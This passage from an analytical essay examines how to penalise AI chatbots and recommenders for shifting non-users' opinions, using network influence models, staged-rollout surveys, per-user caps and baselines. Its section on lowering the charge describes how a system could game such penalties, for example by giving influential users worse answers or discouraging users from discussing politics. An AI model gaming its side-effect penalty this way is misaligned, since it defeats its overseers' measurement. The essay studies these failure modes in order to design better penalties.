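With a stubbornness of 0.2 for everyone, the long-run multiplier is 1.71 for A and 0.76 for the others. If the conversation changes only a user's current opinion, the long-run multiplier is zero.

The same reasoning covers AI-edited text, which a penalty on users' opinions misses. Suppose an assistant tilts one post by e points and the author's own opinion stays the same. In DeGroot's model, reader i shifts by Wᵢⱼ·e, and that shift then spreads according to the reader's own influence weight. Adding up all the readers gives a multiplier of

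N·sⱼ·(1 − Wⱼⱼ),

where Wⱼⱼ is the attention the author pays to her own opinion. This is 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, so a 10-point tilt in one of A's posts eventually adds 6 person-points.

All of this depends on knowing accurately who listens to whom. Suppose a platform's records show the four-person network, but C and D also talk to B at home. Each gives B 0.3 of their attention, taken from the share they gave their own opinion.

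| Who shifts by 10 points | Charge based on the platform's map | True total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 |
| B | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| C or D | 6.7 | 3.3 |

The errors cancel out if the system shifts everybody equally, but training does not favor equal shifts. The system will make shifts in B that a correct penalty would deter, and avoid shifts in C and D that a correct penalty would barely discourage.

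### Recommenders designed for whole networks

The closest published work comes from control theory, the engineering of systems that use feedback to steer something towards a goal. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, designed a recommender that takes social influence into account. It minimises a cost, added up over time, which rewards engagement and penalises four things:

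- polarization, measured as distance from a neutral opinion;
- deviation from the opinions people would settle on without the recommender;
- the strength of the recommendations;
- differences between the recommendations that neighbours receive.

For a single topic, the deviation term is

Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢᵉ)²,

where xᵢ is person i's opinion, xᵢᵉ is the opinion that person would settle on without the recommender, and wᵢ is a weight. If a recommendation moves A and A then moves C, the change in C's opinion enters the cost directly. This is a population-level side-effect penalty whose baseline removes the system for everyone at once. But everyone in the model receives recommendations, so it contains no non-users. A version that included them would keep their deviations in the cost and remove their recommendations.

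A designer who only wanted to limit influence would also leave out the polarization term, because that term rewards the recommender for moving people towards neutral even when they would have held strong opinions without the recommender.

Mariano and Frasca proved that the recommender is well behaved if

deviation weight + polarization weight > (engagement weight)² / (4 × effort weight),

using the largest engagement weight and the smallest of each of the others. With an effort weight of 1 and an engagement weight of 2, the deviation and polarization weights have to total more than 1. If the engagement weight doubles to 4, they have to total more than 4. When engagement counts for too much, the recommender can drive opinions to ever greater extremes, or there may be no best recommendation at all. The examples of these failures each involve one person with opinions on two topics, so they illustrate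 instability rather than spillover.

The design assumes that the recommender knows everyone's current opinion and that the network is known and never changes. The two researchers' follow-up, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), notes that the best policy may need everyone's opinion to make each recommendation. It develops versions that use only some people's opinions but perform less well.

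*Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) drops these assumptions. Its recommender first trains a neural network to infer people's opinions from their clicks, then deliberately varies the content it shows. If changing what one person sees is followed by a change in another's opinion, it infers that the first person influences the second. This produces a table of how much each person's settled opinion responds to what every other person sees.

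Adding up one column of that table would give the total effect of what the platform shows one user. This total is an influence multiplier estimated from behaviour. Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead use the table to reduce extreme opinions while keeping engagement high. In a simulation with 15 users, their recommender had a polarization penalty about 9.3% lower and engagement about 1.3% higher than a version that ignored the network.

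The table has 225 entries for 15 users and would have a trillion for a million users. The training phase also requires showing people random content and then asking for their opinions, which amounts to an experiment on the opinions the penalty is supposed to protect. Non-users such as the brother have no row in the table.

### Charging for spillover that surveys find

A company could avoid mapping the network by launching its system in one region after another, in random order, and having a pollster survey non-users in each. The difference between regions with and without the system gives an estimated spillover ŝ per non-user, with a standard error SE. The penalty could then be

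β × M × (|ŝ| + 1.64 × SE),

where M is the number of non-users. This combines a standard kind of estimate with a margin for uncertainty, and is again a construction rather than a published penalty. With a margin of 1.64 standard errors, the true effect would exceed the amount charged only about one time in 20.

Suppose a country has 7 million non-users and the survey estimates a shift of 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.25. The company is charged for 6.4 million person-points, compared with 3.5 million without the margin for sampling error. A survey four times as large would halve the standard error and reduce the charge to 4.9 million. Without the margin, the company would have little reason to pay for the larger survey. If regulators charged only for statistically significant effects, the company would have a reason to run small surveys that rarely detect anything. The drawback of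 the margin is that a company with a harmless system also pays. If the estimate were zero and the standard error were still 0.25, the company would be charged for 2.9 million person-points.

A release can also be staged across random individuals instead of regions. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu analyse this design in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (2022), with stages such as 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and then 20% of people. They assume that each person responds to combinations of no more than a few contacts who have access. The average outcome is then a polynomial in the share of people with access, so researchers can fit a curve to the early stages and extend it to full release without knowing who is connected to whom.

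The argument also works for people without access, as a penalty for spillover requires. Suppose their average support for the congestion charge is 40 before launch, 40.1 when 10% of people have the chatbot and 40.3 when 20% do. If the response depends on at most two contacts at a time, their average support is 40 + 0.5p + 5p², where p is the share of people with access. At a share of 50%, the predicted spillover is 1.5 points. If the last survey had found 40.25 instead of 40.3, the prediction would fall to 1.0. Cortez and colleagues note that their assumption generally excludes threshold models, so this method could miss an approaching cascade.

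Survey results also come late. If a launch takes six months and the pollster then waits two months for people to talk to one another, the results come after eight months, when the company may have already replaced the model.

Designers also can't tell from one figure for a region which outputs caused the effect. Suppose a slanted answer scores 9 in training and a plain one scores 5. If designers subtract 3 from every score because the opinions of the region's non-users shifted, the slanted answer still scores higher, 6 to 2. The penalty gives the company a reason to act, but it doesn't train the system to prefer the plain answer.

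Designers could give different versions of the system to different regions to learn which version caused more spillover, but they still wouldn't know which answers caused it. They could also use the survey to set a penalty for each answer. If software rated the slant of every answer, and the ratings in a region added up to 20 million points while the spillover was 3.5 million person-points, the penalty in training would be 0.175 per point of slant. This would train the system properly only if slant caused the spillover. If non-users had shifted because users repeated invented facts, training would penalize the wrong feature.

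### Capping each user's shift

A cap avoids predicting where influence goes. Let dᵢ(t) be the difference between person i's opinion with the chatbot and what it would have been without it. Subtracting one version of DeGroot's rule from the other gives

dᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ dⱼ(t).

Each person's shift in the next round is a weighted average of the current shifts, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. If a one-off conversation shifts no user by more than 2 points, nobody ever shifts by more than 2 points, including people who never used the chatbot. Stubbornness doesn't change this, because it only adds the person's own initial shift to the average.

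The argument applies a familiar property of averaging to the effects of an AI system. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) states the more usual version, that opinions in the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models never leave their starting range. The paper found that some language models break this rule. In groups of three AI agents discussing a medical diagnosis, confidence in the correct answer often rose above any agent's starting level. This isn't evidence about people, but human groups can also come up with arguments that no member had at the start.

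The guarantee also fails if people stop listening to those who disagree with them. Suppose a user's support is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, her friend's is 0.31, and each ignores anyone more than 0.2 away. Without the chatbot, they both end up at 0.405. If the chatbot raises her support to 0.52, the gap becomes 0.21, so he ignores her and stays at 0.31. His support ends up 0.095 lower than it would have been, almost five times the 0.02 by which the chatbot raised hers.

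Even where the guarantee holds, it protects individuals and not the population as a whole. In a country of 50 million adults, a 1-point cap allows every adult to shift by 1 point in the same direction, which could decide a close referendum. In the four-person network, a 10-point cap applies equally to A and B, although a shift in A moves the group three times as far as the same shift in B.

Repeated use can defeat a cap that applies to each conversation separately. If every chat moves B by 1 point, the group's weighted average rises by 1/6 of a point each time, and by 10 points after 60 chats. Kanwal and Tran's proposal also adds up differences over time, which limits B's accumulated shift. This restores the protection for individuals, because if B can never be more than 2 points above where he would have been, neither can anyone else. But if B stays at that limit, all four people can gradually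 rise by 2 points, whereas a single 2-point shift would have moved each of them by a third of a point.

Even this protection fails when people have thresholds, meaning they act only once enough others have. In Granovetter's imagined crowd, making one person slightly bolder causes 98 others to act, so no cap above zero can rule out a cascade.

A cap on users' opinions also misses AI-edited text that shifts readers but not its author. Designers could cap the change in each post instead, but the limit on readers' shifts is then different. If no edit moves a post by more than e points and everyone's stubbornness is at least λ, the largest shift D in any reader satisfies

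D ≤ (1 − λ)(D + e), and therefore D ≤ e·(1 − λ)/λ.

Under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, a reader with a stubbornness of 0.2 could eventually shift by up to four times the cap on each edit, because later posts build on opinions that earlier edits have already moved. To keep every reader's shift below 2 points, designers would have to cap edits at 0.5 points. If stubbornness were 0.6, they could allow 3 points. Designers can use this bound to set the cap from the lowest stubbornness they consider plausible.

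### Baselines that friends have already altered

Every version of the penalty needs a baseline of what people would think without the AI system. Once the system is in wide use, the non-users who could provide that baseline have friends who use it, so their opinions may be affected too.

Suppose a chatbot launches in the North, then in the South, and never in the East. Just before the southern launch, posts from the North have already raised support for the congestion charge among southern non-users by 0.3 points and among eastern ones by 0.1. Some months later, the figures are 0.9 and 0.4. A conventional comparison subtracts the change in the East from the change in the South:

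(0.9 − 0.3) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.3.

The system has shifted southern non-users by 0.9 points, so the survey charge would cover only a third of the effect.

In *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers*, Tagawa (2026) breaks such errors into their components. To correct them, Tagawa proposes measuring everyone before any place has adopted the policy or felt its effects, and choosing comparison places whose exposure to the policy matches the alternative being studied. With a baseline from before the northern launch, the estimate in the example rises to 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. It would reach 0.9 only if the comparison region had no exposure to the chatbot.

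Tagawa applied the method to the spread of community health centers in the United States. To estimate the total effect, Tagawa used counties that never opened a center and were more than 75 miles from one as the comparison group. Distance works as a boundary there because patients have to travel, but it works less well for posts, which can reach any region on the day of a launch.

The researcher also has to specify the alternative used for comparison. In one of Tagawa's examples, a place adopts a policy after its neighbour already has. The place is still exposed to its neighbour if the researcher removes only the later adoption, but not if the researcher removes both. A company that paid separately for each launch would want the first comparison, which leaves the influence of earlier launches in the baseline.

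An estimate can even have the wrong sign. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) points out that when places adopt at different times, the usual estimate can give some comparisons negative weights. For example, with weights of 0.7, 0.7 and −0.4, spillovers of 1, 1 and 4 points average to −0.2 points, although all three are positive.

Designers who penalize individual answers can partly avoid the problem by comparing each answer with a default answer given on the same day. Suppose a user's support would have been 40 in a world without the chatbot, but friends who use it have already raised it to 42. A plain answer leaves her at 42 and a slanted one takes her to 45. The penalty for the slanted answer is 3, and the other 2 points are attributed to the answers that persuaded her friends. In models where influences add together, these penalties sum to the system's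 total effect. They don't in models where people act only after influence passes a threshold, because the effect of one answer then depends on how close earlier answers have already brought people to acting.

### Lowering the charge without lowering the harm

Influence weights make the penalty for an informative answer larger for some users than for others. Suppose an informative answer is worth 10 points to a user and shifts her opinion by 6, while a vague answer is worth 3 and shifts nobody's opinion. With β set to 1, the informative answer scores 10 − 4 = 6 for B, so he gets it. It scores 10 − 12 = −2 for A, so she gets the vague answer, which scores 3. The system would learn to give worse answers to influential users, such as teachers, journalists and popular friends.

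Designers can prevent this by applying the average multiplier to every user. The penalty is then 1 per point of shift for everyone, the informative answer scores 4, and all four people get it. The total penalty is still right if the system shifts influential and ordinary users equally. But it no longer discourages the system from concentrating its influence on A, which was the main benefit of the weights.

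A system can also reduce spillover by discouraging its users from talking about a subject. It might describe the congestion charge as a private matter, or as a subject that ruins family dinners. If the penalty uses weights from a fixed map, this doesn't help the system, because the penalty stays the same whether or not the woman speaks to her brother. A penalty based on surveys does fall, because the brother's opinion really does shift less when his sister stops talking to him about politics.

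Since a regional figure gives no feedback on individual answers, the system is unlikely to learn this trick from the survey penalty alone. The company might still select for it by keeping whichever version produced the least spillover, much as the selection step in Krueger and colleagues' experiments favoured behaviour that training had not rewarded. To remove the advantage, designers could base the penalty on how often people discuss the subject after using a default version, an idea borrowed from path-specific training. They could also survey users about how often they discuss politics and treat a fall as a separate side effect.

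Companies can manipulate a survey more directly by asking about topics on which the system has little effect, or by waiting until much of the effect has faded. An outside pollster who keeps the topics and dates secret would make both harder. According to *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, the EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to undergo independent audits and give vetted researchers access to study systemic risks. But the paper argues that EU law is unlikely to prevent harm from the slant AI adds to people's posts, and that it is unclear whether the AI Act requires developers to test for that slant.

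### True information

A shift in opinion can be an improvement. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman that the manufacturer has recalled a heater like her brother's, and she warns him. His belief about the heater changes because of a system he has never used, and all three methods penalize the system for this. In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues conceded that their own penalty has a similar problem. Any list of safe shifts is unlikely to be complete, they noted, so the penalty will also fall on some safe recommenders.

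Much of the problem goes away if the penalty counts only the difference between the shift the chatbot causes and the shift an accurate default answer would cause. If a plain account of the evidence would raise the woman's support for the congestion charge by 6 points and the chatbot's actual answer raises it by 9, the system is penalized for 3. The warning about the heater adds no penalty if the default answer would have included it. A cap can also apply to the difference. A 2-point cap on the difference would allow the plain account and rule out the chatbot's slanted answer, whereas a 2-point cap on the whole shift would forbid both.

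The penalty doesn't count the default answer's own influence, so a company could write a persuasive default and incur no penalty for matching it. Someone else should therefore choose the default or at least review it. Reviewers can check the facts in the heater answer, but for the congestion charge they must also decide what counts as balanced, which fact-checking can't settle.

To separate the two kinds of shift, a pollster would need to ask non-users separate questions, such as whether they believe a specific false claim about the charge and whether they support the charge. The company could then pay only for the spread of the false claim. It would pay nothing if its system changed opinions with true but carefully selected facts.

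### The privacy of non-users

To calculate influence weights, a company needs to know whom its users talk to, and many of those people never agreed to have their details recorded. The record a company builds on someone who has never signed up is called a shadow profile. It typically starts with information that users supply, such as their address books.

Contacts can reveal a person's likely opinions as well as his name. Suppose the chatbot's maker knows that five of its users are friends of the brother, and that four support the congestion charge and one opposes it. If the town is evenly split and each friend has an 80% chance of being on the same side as him, independently of the others, each supporter makes the odds that he supports the charge four times higher, and the opponent makes them four times lower. The combined odds are 64 to 1, or about 98%. Real friends' opinions are not independent,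 so the true figure would be lower, but the company could still guess his politics fairly confidently even though he has never used its product.

Inferring the network from behaviour doesn't avoid the problem. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that platforms may be unable to see social ties because people have chosen to hide them, but their method infers who influences whom anyway. A penalty that relied on this method would protect people's opinions by overriding their decision to keep their ties private.

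The other methods need less information about non-users. A cap needs none. A survey needs some, but people can refuse to answer it, and the pollster can give the company a regional average without sharing individual answers.

Influence weights can also be calculated without names in one simple case. If friendships are mutual, and everyone gives the same share of attention to their own opinion and divides the rest equally among their contacts, then DeGroot's influence weights are proportional to people's numbers of contacts. A user's multiplier is their number of contacts divided by the average number. In the four-person network, the average is 1.5. A has three contacts, so A's multiplier is 2, the same as before. B has one contact, so B's multiplier is 0.67.

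A company could therefore ask users how many people they regularly discuss politics with, without asking who those people are. A user who answers 12 when the population average is 8 would get a multiplier of 1.5. The shortcut is less accurate when people don't divide their attention equally, because it would give a doctor whose three friends all defer to her the same multiplier as someone whose three friends rarely listen.
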